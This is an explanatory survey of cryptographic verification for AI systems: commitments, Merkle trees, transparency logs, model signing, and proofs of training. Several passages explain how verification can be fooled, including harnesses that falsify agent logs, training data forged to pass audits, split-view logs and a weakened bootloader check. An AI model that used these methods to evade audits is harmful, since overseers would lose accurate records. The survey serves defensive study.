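# Verifiable commitments and third-party verification for AI systems

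## What does it mean to prove what an AI system was or did?

In AI governance, verification means that outsiders check what a company or government says about an AI model it has built or operates. A developer may claim that a model passed a safety test, that the training data left out certain material, or that customers get the version they pay for. Outsiders can rarely check these claims directly, because the model is on the developer's machines and the developer has commercial or security reasons to keep it there. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes the goal as being able to demonstrate what people did or did not do in creating and deploying an AI system. He compares the difficulty to arms control, where information can be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. The methods come mostly from cryptography, but many are borrowed from financial auditing and weapons inspection.

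Suppose a hypothetical laboratory announces that its model M passed a safety test on 1 March and that customers who ask for M in September still get M. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls the party in the laboratory's position the Prover and the party that checks its claims the Verifier, which here might be a regulator or a large customer. The Verifier did not witness the test, so in September it has to rely on what the Prover recorded at the time and on any records others happened to make.

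### Four kinds of claim

The announcement is too vague to check as written. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim must name its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes each record, before anyone looks at the evidence. For M, the laboratory would have to specify the version of the test, the pass mark, the weights file and the number of attempts. With these details added, the announcement contains four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

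The identity claim is that the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, are the same in the file the laboratory tested on 1 March and the file its servers load in September. Customers cannot see which weights the servers load. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that a provider can serve a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, and that the difference in quality may be hard to notice by hand.

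A model's history is how the laboratory made its weights. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists dataset versions, training scripts, the software environment, settings and random seeds, the type of chip, and start and end times as what a claim about that history should cover. The paper's scheme binds the signed list to the exact bytes of one model file, so nobody can pass off one model's training record as another's.

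Conduct is what M answered or did, such as the replies that earned the pass on 1 March or an email M sent in September while working as an agent. Even a perfect record of M's weights does not show what M wrote in that email. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the same distinction between the provenance of an agent (which model, which data, who deployed it) and the provenance of what the agent produces.

Completeness is the further claim that nothing is missing. The laboratory might leave out that M failed the same test on 20 February and again on the 27th. It might also show that a million September answers came from M, but leave out that a second model handled the overflow on busy days.

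Completeness is the hardest of the four claims to prove. The Prover can support the others by producing a file, a training record or an answer, but no object corresponds to the absence of a failed test. Zhao's short proof compares two laboratories that hand over identical records. One ran the test once and passed, and the other ran it nine times and kept only the pass. Any rule that reads only those records must return the same verdict for both, so a rule that never errs can only answer "undecidable". Signatures and other seals do not help, because an unrecorded run does not change the recorded entries.

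Financial auditors have long separated the two questions. ISA 315, the auditing standard Zhao borrows from, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event that happened is in the books). Auditors test completeness by tracing outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, into the books. One authentic record of a failure on 20 February refutes "M never failed", but supporting that claim takes an independent record that would have caught any failure, such as the log of an outside firm through which every test run has to pass. Refuting a claim also requires a complete record when the violation is an absence. To show that an approval is missing, for example, the Verifier needs a complete list of approvals. Zhao's theorem is close to a tautology once stated, and it assumes that whoever writes the independent record is accurate and beyond the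 Prover's control. It is still useful because vendors do offer signed logs as if the signature were sufficient proof.

A harness is the program that drives an AI agent, calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen harness frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. They then made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out a model reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness kept a hash chain over the log, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, and the chain still verified in all 28 runs. Records can also be wrong without anyone being dishonest. When SWE-agent, a widely used harness, was run unmodified with GPT-5.5, in 19 of 28 runs it saved records that lacked tool calls the model had made.

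A second record did help. The researchers kept a ledger outside the harness, at the points where the harness calls the model and acts on its environment, and checked each record against the other. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms on 84 clean records. A language model audited the sixteen frameworks, and a model from another vendor agreed on fifteen, so the audit's count is a little less trustworthy than the experimental results. The researchers also kept the ledger in their own sandbox, whereas in the case of M, somebody other than the laboratory would have to keep it.

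Large-scale training allows a different way to establish completeness. Shavit proposes that a Prover show that it did not carry out a forbidden training run by accounting for the runs its chips did carry out. This evidence is only as reliable as the Verifier's count of the Prover's chips.

### A Prover who cheats only when it looks safe

How strong the evidence must be depends on how the other party might behave. Cryptographers traditionally designed for two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should, while a malicious one may do anything. Guarding against malicious adversaries requires a lot of computation, but guarding only against semi-honest ones is too weak when the parties don't already trust each other. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, who is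 willing to cheat but not to be caught. They thought this model fit business, finance, politics and diplomacy, where being caught damages reputations.

Under their definition, a procedure has deterrence factor ε if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. Cheating may still succeed, but the cheater runs a known risk of being caught. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other picks one at random to open and inspect, which gives ε = 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε rises to 9/10. The probability applies to each attempt to cheat, so a party that cheats in one run out of 100 can be caught only in that run, however good the inspection is.

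Shavit assumes the Prover is a covert adversary of this kind, and most proposals for checking AI developers make sense only under a similar assumption. It fits a company that hopes to sell M for years better than a case where one violation could bring so large a gain that later exposure hardly matters, since Aumann and Lindell say that a covert adversary weighs the risk against the benefit. Deterrence also requires someone to act when cheating is discovered. *Calling Out Cheaters* observes that in the basic version of the model, the party that catches a cheat has no way to convince a judge. The paper adds a certificate that the honest party can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. A customer who found in September that the laboratory had swapped M would want such a certificate as proof.

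### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. So the laboratory can publish the hash of M's weights on 1 March, and an inspector with access to the servers in September can hash the file there and compare. If even one weight differs, the hashes will not match. A customer who sees only the model's answers cannot make this comparison and needs another way to check the model.

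Proving something with a hash depends on the exact format of the underlying document and on independent evidence of the date. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes for software vulnerabilities whose details it has not yet disclosed, so that it can show later what it had found without helping attackers now. To make each hash reproducible, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* specifies the document's format, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces between them, because one stray space would give a different hash. Anthropic says that the "date committed" in the ledger comes from its internal records and can be earlier than the day on which it computed or first listed the hash. Since a hash doesn't show when it was made, proving that it existed by a given date requires that somebody else had seen it by then, or that it was already in a transparency log, a public list from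 which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

A digital signature adds the author. The laboratory signs a statement with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The Verifier thereby learns that the statement came from the holder of the key and that nobody has altered it since. Whether it is true is another matter, and a signed falsehood verifies as well as a signed truth. (Attestation applies the same tool to hardware: a key inside a chip signs a statement of which software the chip is running.)

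A commitment fixes a piece of data without showing it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message, ρ is a freshly drawn random value and com is what the Prover publishes. The Prover opens the commitment by revealing m and ρ, which lets anyone recompute com. A commitment scheme must be hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same com to a different message.

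The random value, usually called a salt, is easy to leave out, but without it others may be able to guess the answer. Suppose someone asks an AI forecaster in January whether a law will pass by June. To get credit for a correct forecast without influencing the vote, the forecaster publishes the SHA-256 hash of its answer, "yes". Anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches, so the commitment is binding but doesn't hide the answer. If the forecaster instead joins a random 256-bit salt to the answer and hashes the two together, a reader would have to try about 2^256 salts (a number with 78 digits) for each possible answer. In June the forecaster reveals the salt and the word "yes", and anyone can quickly repeat the calculation. The forecaster cannot switch to "no", because it would have to find a second salt that gives the same hash when joined to "no".

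The forecaster can still cheat by publishing two commitments in January, one to "yes" and one to "no", then in June opening whichever came true. Both properties hold and the opened forecast is authentic, but the track record is worthless. This is the completeness problem again. Cryptography alone does not solve it, but a rule allowing only one registered forecast per question does. A laboratory could similarly commit to fifty candidate models and open only the commitment to the one that passed.

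A commitment to M's weights at the time of the test rules out a later switch. The laboratory can open the commitment to an inspector, or use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that an answer came from the committed weights and reveals nothing else about them. But an audit can still mislead if the provider sees the test data before committing to a model. Luck and colleagues showed this by forging training data to suit the audit, which produced a model that scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh examples from the same source. The cryptography was sound, and the model had in fact passed the audit. Of the nine published schemes they reviewed, six were at least partly open to this attack. Their remedy is to keep the test data independent of both the model and its training data, which for M means committing to the weights first and using fresh test questions afterwards.

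### One hash for a million records

The laboratory's September claim covers many answers, and publishing a separate commitment for each would be clumsy. A Merkle tree lets the laboratory publish one commitment for all of them. The laboratory hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash is left, the Merkle root. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a million records need 20 rounds (2^20 is 1,048,576).

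To prove that an answer belongs to the set, the laboratory provides the answer and 20 neighbouring hashes, one from each round. The Verifier combines them in order and compares the result with the published root. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, at 32 bytes each, and a set of a billion records would need only 30 hashes. To change a record after publication without changing the root, the laboratory would have to find a different input with the same hash somewhere along the path. Records that are easy to guess, such as "pass" and "fail", each need a salt. Otherwise the neighbouring hashes would reveal them, as the forecaster's hash did.

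A membership proof lets someone who holds a record check that it is in the set. If the laboratory publishes a root for each day of September, a customer who saved an answer can ask for the 20 hashes that prove its inclusion, and a laboratory that left the answer out cannot provide them. The customers' copies thus serve as a second record, but only for the answers they kept and checked. *Right to History* (2026), which uses such Merkle proofs for the actions of AI agents, accordingly lists completeness and integrity as separate properties that its system must secure.

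### How many records to check

No Verifier can examine a million answers in detail, so it draws some at random. Let x be the share of records that are false and m the number drawn. One draw misses the false records with probability 1 − x. All m draws miss them with probability (1 − x)^m, so the chance of finding at least one is

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − x)^m.

If 1% of the records are false and the Verifier draws 300, the chance of detection is 95%. If only 0.01% are false, the chance falls to 3%. When a fraction x of the records is false, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/x draws, which is 300 in the first case and 30,000 in the second.

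The formula treats every draw as independent, but a real Verifier would not pick the same record twice. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives the exact version for a customer checking whether a storage company still has her file. With n records of which k are false, the chance that all draws miss is (n − k)/n for the first draw, times (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) for the second, and so on. The simple formula with x = k/n gives a lower bound on the chance of finding a false record, so it is cautious. In the paper's example, 460 draws from a file of 10,000 blocks find a 1% corruption with a probability above 99%. The size of the file hardly affects this result, so 460 draws would work as well for ten billion blocks if 1% of them were bad.

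That proviso favours the Prover, who decides how much to falsify. Aumann and Lindell call the detection probability the deterrence factor, and a covert adversary facing 300 draws would avoid faking 1% of the records but might well risk faking 0.01%. If only one record in a million is false, 300 draws have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Ateniese and colleagues concede that spot checks alone fail against very small corruptions, so they store the file with enough redundancy for its owner to reconstruct a few lost blocks. That repair does not carry over to M, because the owner of a file prepares the redundancy before handing the file over, while the laboratory writes its own records. The laboratory may need to falsify only one entry, such as the failed safety test of 20 February, rewritten as a pass. Random draws suit claims about bulk, such as which model served the September traffic, but when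 a claim depends on a handful of records, each one needs to be checked.

The draws must also happen after the Prover publishes the Merkle root and use randomness it could not predict. Otherwise, the Prover could make sure the chosen records would pass before committing to them. The Verifier can only draw from the list it receives, so a record the laboratory never entered cannot be selected, whatever the value of m. Shavit's design avoids this problem by sampling chips, which can be traced through the supply chain even if their owner doesn't report them.

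## How can a record be made that cannot be changed unnoticed?

No technique stops a laboratory from editing its own files, but cryptography can make the edits detectable if someone outside the laboratory's control holds a copy of the Merkle root, a short value computed from all the records. Until someone does, the laboratory can alter an entry, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original.

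### Recording a model release

Suppose the laboratory releases M as 200 weight files, with a configuration file and a tokenizer, the table used to split text into units the model can read. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing all of these files together. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. A user who downloads M hashes the files again, compares the results with the list and checks the signature. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

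Hashing a model of a terabyte or more takes a while, and every change to the weights requires a new hash and signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on graphics chips and arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, so that only the changed parts of a model need hashing again.

A signing key that stays in use for years can leak, and an insider who has it can sign anything. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid long-lived keys. The training software proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the laboratory ships M with proof that the log contains them. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires. If an insider signs a rogue model in the laboratory's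 name, that signature also appears in the log, but someone at the laboratory has to monitor the log to notice it.

An outside party also needs to confirm the date. Under RFC 3161, the internet's time-stamping protocol, the laboratory sends M's hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the two together without seeing the model. The stamp proves that the file existed by 1 March, but the file could be older. To show that a record is no older than a given date, its writer can include a value that nobody could have known earlier, such as that morning's root from a busy public log. Together, the value and the stamp show that the record was made between two known times, provided the authority is honest about the time. A cautious laboratory would therefore get stamps from several authorities.

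### Recording what an agent does

An agent acts continually, so its operator needs a record that can grow. The simplest is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The entry for M's September email might hold the time, the tool M called, the text it sent and the mail server's reply. If someone edits entry 400 afterwards, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

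The operator, however, has all the entries and can quickly recompute the chain from entry 400 onwards. An outsider can detect the edit only if they kept a later hash from the original chain. Operators therefore need to send out the latest hash at intervals. They can still falsify anything recorded since they last sent one, which is up to an hour of entries if they send it hourly.

Proofs from a chain are also long. To show that entry 400 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the operator has to supply a hash for each of the 999,600 entries that follow, while a proof from a Merkle tree takes only about 20. In an August Internet-Draft, Mih (2026) proposes a tree-based format for logs that operators keep themselves. An entry is typically the hash of a signed record, so the record can stay private. The operator periodically signs a checkpoint, which fixes the log's contents at a given size,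 and other parties verify that each checkpoint is consistent with the earlier ones they received. The format would suit an agent's action log, but it is one person's draft, due to expire in March 2027, and not an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard.

### A public list that can only grow

This design comes from Certificate Transparency, which was developed to protect the web. Browsers rely on certificates to know that they have reached the real site, but a certification authority can mistakenly certify an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162) specifies public logs in which authorities enter the certificates they issue. The logs let a domain's owner find a bad certificate, but don't prevent one from being issued. The same mechanism would work for any data, including hashes of models.

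A transparency log supports two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof is a Merkle membership proof for one entry in the log. A consistency proof shows that today's log begins with exactly the entries in yesterday's log, in the same order.

If a log held three entries yesterday and holds seven today, the operator can prove that the two versions are consistent by supplying four hashes: H(3), H(4), H(1–2) and H(5–7), where H(1–2) is the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, and so on. The Verifier first joins H(1–2) with H(3), which must give yesterday's root. It then joins H(3) with H(4), puts H(1–2) in front to get H(1–4), and adds H(5–7), which must give today's root. Both calculations use the same H(1–2) and H(3), so the first three entries cannot have changed. If the operator had altered entry 2, for example, H(1–2) would be different and could not produce both roots. For a log of a million entries,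 the proof takes at most 21 hashes.

When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp that serves as a receipt. Anyone with a receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the operator can't produce one, the receipt is evidence against the operator. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that users of newer logs check the inclusion proof instead of relying on the receipt.

Even an honest operator cannot quietly correct a mistake in such a list. In September 2025 a software bug put incorrect data into two entries of a certificate log run by IPng, a network operator. IPng retired that log and started a replacement.

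### When the operator keeps two lists

A dishonest operator can get around both proofs by keeping two lists. To get one customer to accept a doctored copy of M, the operator shows that customer a list that includes the doctored copy's hash. Everyone else, including the laboratory's own staff who watch for unauthorised releases, sees a list without it. Each list has a valid root and grows properly, so every proof succeeds for everyone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

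The customer and the staff would discover the trick if they compared roots, but they may never meet. Newer systems therefore use witnesses, independent parties that countersign a log's checkpoints. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new checkpoint only after verifying a consistency proof against the checkpoints it signed before. One honest witness is enough to show that entries have only been added to the log. To rule out two lists, users require signatures from at least N of M known witnesses.

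Requiring signatures from N of M witnesses protects against conflicting lists only when N is more than half of M. If there are 15 witnesses and users require ten signatures, any two sets of ten share at least five members. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting lists, so the operator would need at least five dishonest witnesses. If users require only seven signatures, the operator can show one list to seven witnesses and the other to a different seven, and all of them can be honest. In general, the operator needs at least 2N − M dishonest witnesses. This assumes that everyone draws on the same pool of witnesses. If the customers and the people monitoring the log trust entirely separate witnesses, the operator can show each group a different tree, according to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a log for signatures.

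Witness networks are still small. transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 dedicated devices, but a single team is behind the whole network, and the article says more independent organisations would make it stronger. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing and a staging witness in operation and a production witness still under construction.

### What AI companies record today

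Model signing is the most established of these practices. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025) and published the file format in June. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI, an industry coalition, approved further guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), in September 2025.

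A signature protects users only if someone checks it, and checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers load models, found that producers sign their models but that enforcement when a server downloads one "remains manual". Tools that refuse unsigned models exist, but operators have to install them and mark the workloads they should cover.

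Many users also run a different file from the one the developer signed. To make a model fit on a home computer, someone (usually a third party) quantizes it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The developer's signature doesn't cover the quantized file, and a third party's signature proves only who published it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantized files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. None of the 198 that contained weights recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

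The files were bound to fail the part of the test that covers the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), because their format has no field for it. This makes the result sound worse than it is, so Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most popular 4-bit format. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight files they tried, bit for bit, on one common type of processor. Publishers could therefore fix much of the problem by recording more details.

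Apple and Meta instead use logs to let users' devices check the software on a cloud server before sending private data there. When Apple announced its system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024, it promised to publish the software image of every production build and to include these releases in an append-only log (quoted in Willison, 2024). According to Apple's statement in 9to5Mac, the images include the operating system and, in readable form, some of the low-level firmware. Users' devices send data only to servers that can attest to running listed software. When Apple revised its security guide on 7 July 2026, it named "verifiable transparency" as one of eight core principles, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company documents.

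Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, third version) describes a log that an outside company, Cloudflare, keeps for WhatsApp's AI features. Cloudflare timestamps and signs the hashes of the system's programs, models and system prompts, and the WhatsApp app checks the server against these entries before sending a request. Eligible researchers can obtain the programs, but Meta keeps the models and prompts private, so outsiders see only their hashes. Meta says in a footnote that the log is not based on a Merkle tree and is "a simple log maintained by a third party". Users therefore depend on Cloudflare's honesty rather than on a consistency proof.

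The security firm Trail of Bits had raised this dependence before. Its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) listed 28 issues, including that the log relied on a "centralized honest party" and that log entries never expired. According to Meta's current white paper, entries now last on the order of weeks for the base software and months for models.

Outsiders also could not rebuild the software from its source code, a problem the firm rated as more severe. Trail of Bits imagined an engineer who adds a modified bootloader to a routine update. The new bootloader compares only the first 4 bytes of a hash instead of all 32. Meta approves the update and logs its correct hash, and the software passes every ordinary test. Later the engineer searches for a malicious file whose hash starts with the right 4 bytes, which takes about four billion attempts and is easy for a computer. The log would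 still be accurate, but nobody would know what the logged software did. Trail of Bits marked the issue as partially resolved.

European law will require records without requiring any of this protection. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, providers must build high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither article mentions hashes, signatures or copies held by outsiders, so a provider could comply with a log that it can edit without trace. The duty doesn't apply yet, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028.

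### When an AI agent says it has made up its mind

People who deal with an AI agent may also want a record of what it decided or promised, but with a chat model there may be nothing to record. For example, the model might say it has thought of a number between one and ten and ask the user to guess it. The model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far, so a number that isn't in that text usually isn't stored anywhere.

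Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The model answers questions about an object it has supposedly chosen, then names one that fits its answers. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests with number guessing in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, and found that models' answers were often inconsistent with the model having chosen any number. A model that reasons in a hidden scratchpad can write a number there, but this helps only if the provider keeps the scratchpad and feeds it back to the model on later turns.

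An agent that says "I have fixed my bid and won't change it" may not have fixed a bid. A commit-and-reveal step makes the claim checkable. The agent writes the bid down, a software tool turns it into a salted commitment, and the agent sends the commitment to the other side and opens it later. The tool is necessary because language models are poor at producing random numbers and computing hashes unaided. Balan and colleagues note that a commitment can also prove that a message did not depend on information that came out afterwards. In a sealed auction between two agents, for example, both send their commitments before either opens one, so neither can adjust its bid to the other's.

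The auction needs two more rules to be safe. First, each agent must include its name in the message it commits to. Otherwise, an agent could copy a rival's commitment, wait for the rival to open it and then open its own in the same way, which guarantees a tie. Second, the auctioneer must take a deposit from each agent in advance and keep it if the agent doesn't open its bid. Cryptography can't force an agent to open its bid once it sees that it would do better to withdraw.

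### Showing the code behind a promise

If the committed message is "I will deliver the data on Friday", opening the commitment proves that the agent made this promise, but not that the data will arrive. One proposal for making a promise believable in advance is for agents to show each other the code that will determine their actions.

The idea comes from game theory. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In an ordinary single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and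 defects otherwise. If both submit this program, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects.

The weakness of requiring the programs to be identical is that two programs with the same strategy but a different variable name would defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues (2014) designed a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They used Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, to show that two such programs will find the proof. Critch (2019) extended the result to programs with limited computing power.

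Oesterheld (2019) replaced proof with simulation. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one program in the chain cooperates outright and the others copy it. With ε at 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Against this program, one that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, because its opponent cooperates only 5% of the time. It would get 3 by cooperating.

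These results are about short programs and apply poorly to an agent built on a large language model. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, about which nobody can prove much, and companies rarely want to give those weights to a rival for simulation. The other side also needs assurance that the code it read is the code that is running, which requires something like hardware attestation. Even then, the agent could keep the bargain while its owner breaks it through a different account.

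A more basic difficulty is that readable code makes threats credible as well as promises. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself if the others worked against it. These outcomes include fair bargains, but also lopsided ones in which one agent uses its code to threaten the other with punishment for refusing. Agents that can read each other's code still have to agree on which outcome to aim for.

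### Entries that are false or missing

None of these methods tests whether an entry was true when its author wrote it. Witnesses don't look at the content. In transparency.dev's example of a log for firmware, the basic software inside devices, a witness can't tell whether the logged firmware is legitimate. Auditors who know the field have to check that. If the laboratory enters "passed" for a test that M failed, the log at most prevents the laboratory from later denying that it wrote the entry, which gives an investigator a definite claim to compare with other evidence.

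Missing entries are a harder problem, but Certificate Transparency offers a partial solution. Laurie and colleagues intend for browsers to eventually refuse certificates that don't appear in a log, which would force the certificate authorities to log them all. Apple's devices similarly refuse to send data to a server whose software isn't logged. Unlogged certificates and software can still exist, but browsers and devices that enforce these rules won't accept them. Companies that deal with AI agents could adopt a similar rule. For instance, a bank could reject an agent's payment order unless it came with proof that the order was in the agent's log.

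The method depends on a recipient who can refuse what they are given. M's failed test on 20 February involved no such recipient, because the laboratory ran the test on its own machines and never needed anyone to accept the result.

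## How can a developer prove how a model was trained?

Outsiders don't see a model being trained, but training leaves a trail that they can check afterwards. A model learns in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each weight should change to reduce the model's error on them, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇L(Wₜ₋₁).

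Here Wₜ is all the model's weights after step t, L is the loss, which measures the error on the batch, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Anyone who has the weights at step 1,000 and the next hundred batches can work out roughly what the weights at step 1,100 should be.

Suppose the laboratory claims that M was trained only on a declared dataset, and that the dataset contained none of the questions from the safety test of 1 March. Nobody can recover a list of training examples from a model's final weights, so the laboratory has to supply a training transcript: the data, code, settings, random seeds and weights saved during training. The transcript is strong evidence only if it would be hard to produce a false one that passes inspection.

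### Replaying parts of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme designed partly for disputes over stolen models, in which the real owner could produce a log of the training and the thief could not. The Prover, who trains the model, saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each batch, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The Prover then encrypts the log for the Verifier, signs it and can have it timestamped.

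The Verifier first checks the initial weights. Untrained weights are random numbers from a known distribution, and a statistical test can detect weights that don't fit it. In the experiments, the test detected training after about seven steps for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and after one step for the larger ResNet-50. If training began from an existing model, the Prover needs a log for that model too. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization.

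Next the Verifier loads the saved weights at the start of a segment, reruns the k steps and compares the result with the next saved weights. The two sets of weights never match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Jia and colleagues measured how quickly these differences grow, as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying one step of ResNet-20 gave an error of 0.001. Replaying all 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and batches gave 0.955, so the two copies ended up almost as far apart as independently trained models. A software mode that removes some of the randomness reduced this to 0.569, but it lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and didn't help with ResNet-50. The Verifier therefore has to replay short segments and accept any result within a tolerance δ, set above the error that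 an honest replay produces and below the distance between independently trained models.

Developers routinely save weights once per epoch (one pass through the data), and Jia and colleagues found that this was often enough to keep the error well below that of unrelated models. But checking can still take a lot of compute. Replaying Q segments of k steps in each of E epochs takes E × Q × k steps. Their runs had 200 epochs of 390 steps, so with one save per epoch, replaying one segment per epoch repeats the entire training. Saving every 39 steps cuts the replay to a tenth but requires about 2,000 saved copies of the model instead of 200.

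Jia and colleagues have the Verifier replay the training segments with the largest changes to the model in each epoch. They reason that honest changes tend to be small and that a forger's errors would show up most in the large ones. Checking only these segments saves work, but a forger can use the same rule to work out in advance which segments need to be genuine.

They also argued that forging a log backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training, since every reversed step requires at least one gradient calculation. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that later papers found less compute-intensive ways to forge logs that pass the check.

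### Letting the data choose the seed

Proof-of-Learning only has to stop forgers who want to spend less than the original training cost. A laboratory that wants to hide what M learned from has different motives, and might happily pay for a second training run to produce a convincing false transcript. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore define a stricter problem, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The Prover has trained weights W* on a dataset D*. A valid protocol must satisfy two conditions, with δ₁ and δ₂ both small:

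- The Verifier accepts an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- The Verifier rejects a transcript that names any other dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible amount of computing the Prover spends on the forgery.

Choi and colleagues offer heuristic tests that together catch the attacks published up to then, but don't claim to meet this definition.

Replaying the training doesn't detect some of those attacks, because the steps in the false transcript do lead to the final weights. The laboratory could choose starting weights that are already close to M's and claim they were random. It could also craft examples, or reorder existing ones, so that each step moves the weights towards M's.

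To block both tricks, Choi and colleagues take the choice of starting weights and data order away from the Prover. The seed for the run is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand),

where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function and ∘ means joining. The last term, s_rand, is a 32-bit number that the Prover picks, so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. Public generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. They also determine which examples the Prover leaves out of training as a validation set.

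Changing one character in one example gives a different seed and an unrelated training order. To write an example that moves the weights in a particular direction, a forger has to know the weights at the moment the model trains on it. Those weights depend on the order, which depends on the hash of the example the forger hasn't written yet.

The defence rests partly on an informal argument that networks with different random starts end up far apart. Choi and colleagues point out that this is false for simple linear models, which converge to the same solution from any start. For larger networks, they argue that reordering the units inside a layer changes the weights but not the behaviour, so an enormous number of end points are equally good. They do not establish exactly when these end points are far enough apart. Nor does s_rand solve the completeness problem, since a laboratory can train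 with many values of it and submit only the run it likes best.

### Testing for recently seen data

Replay is too expensive to use on every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for something cheaper. They found that a language model temporarily fits the examples it has just trained on slightly better than text it hasn't seen. They measure this as

mem(d, W) = E[L(d′, W)] − L(d, W),

which is the average loss on validation examples d′ minus the loss on the example d. The quantity they mostly test is the change between two neighbouring checkpoints, mem(d, Wᵢ) − mem(d, Wᵢ₋₁). Suppose the average validation loss is 3.20 at both checkpoints, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.25 to 3.05. Its memorization rises from −0.05 to 0.15, a change of 0.20, which suggests that the passage was in the batches between the two checkpoints. A single passage proves little, but a sample of several hundred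 can be convincing.

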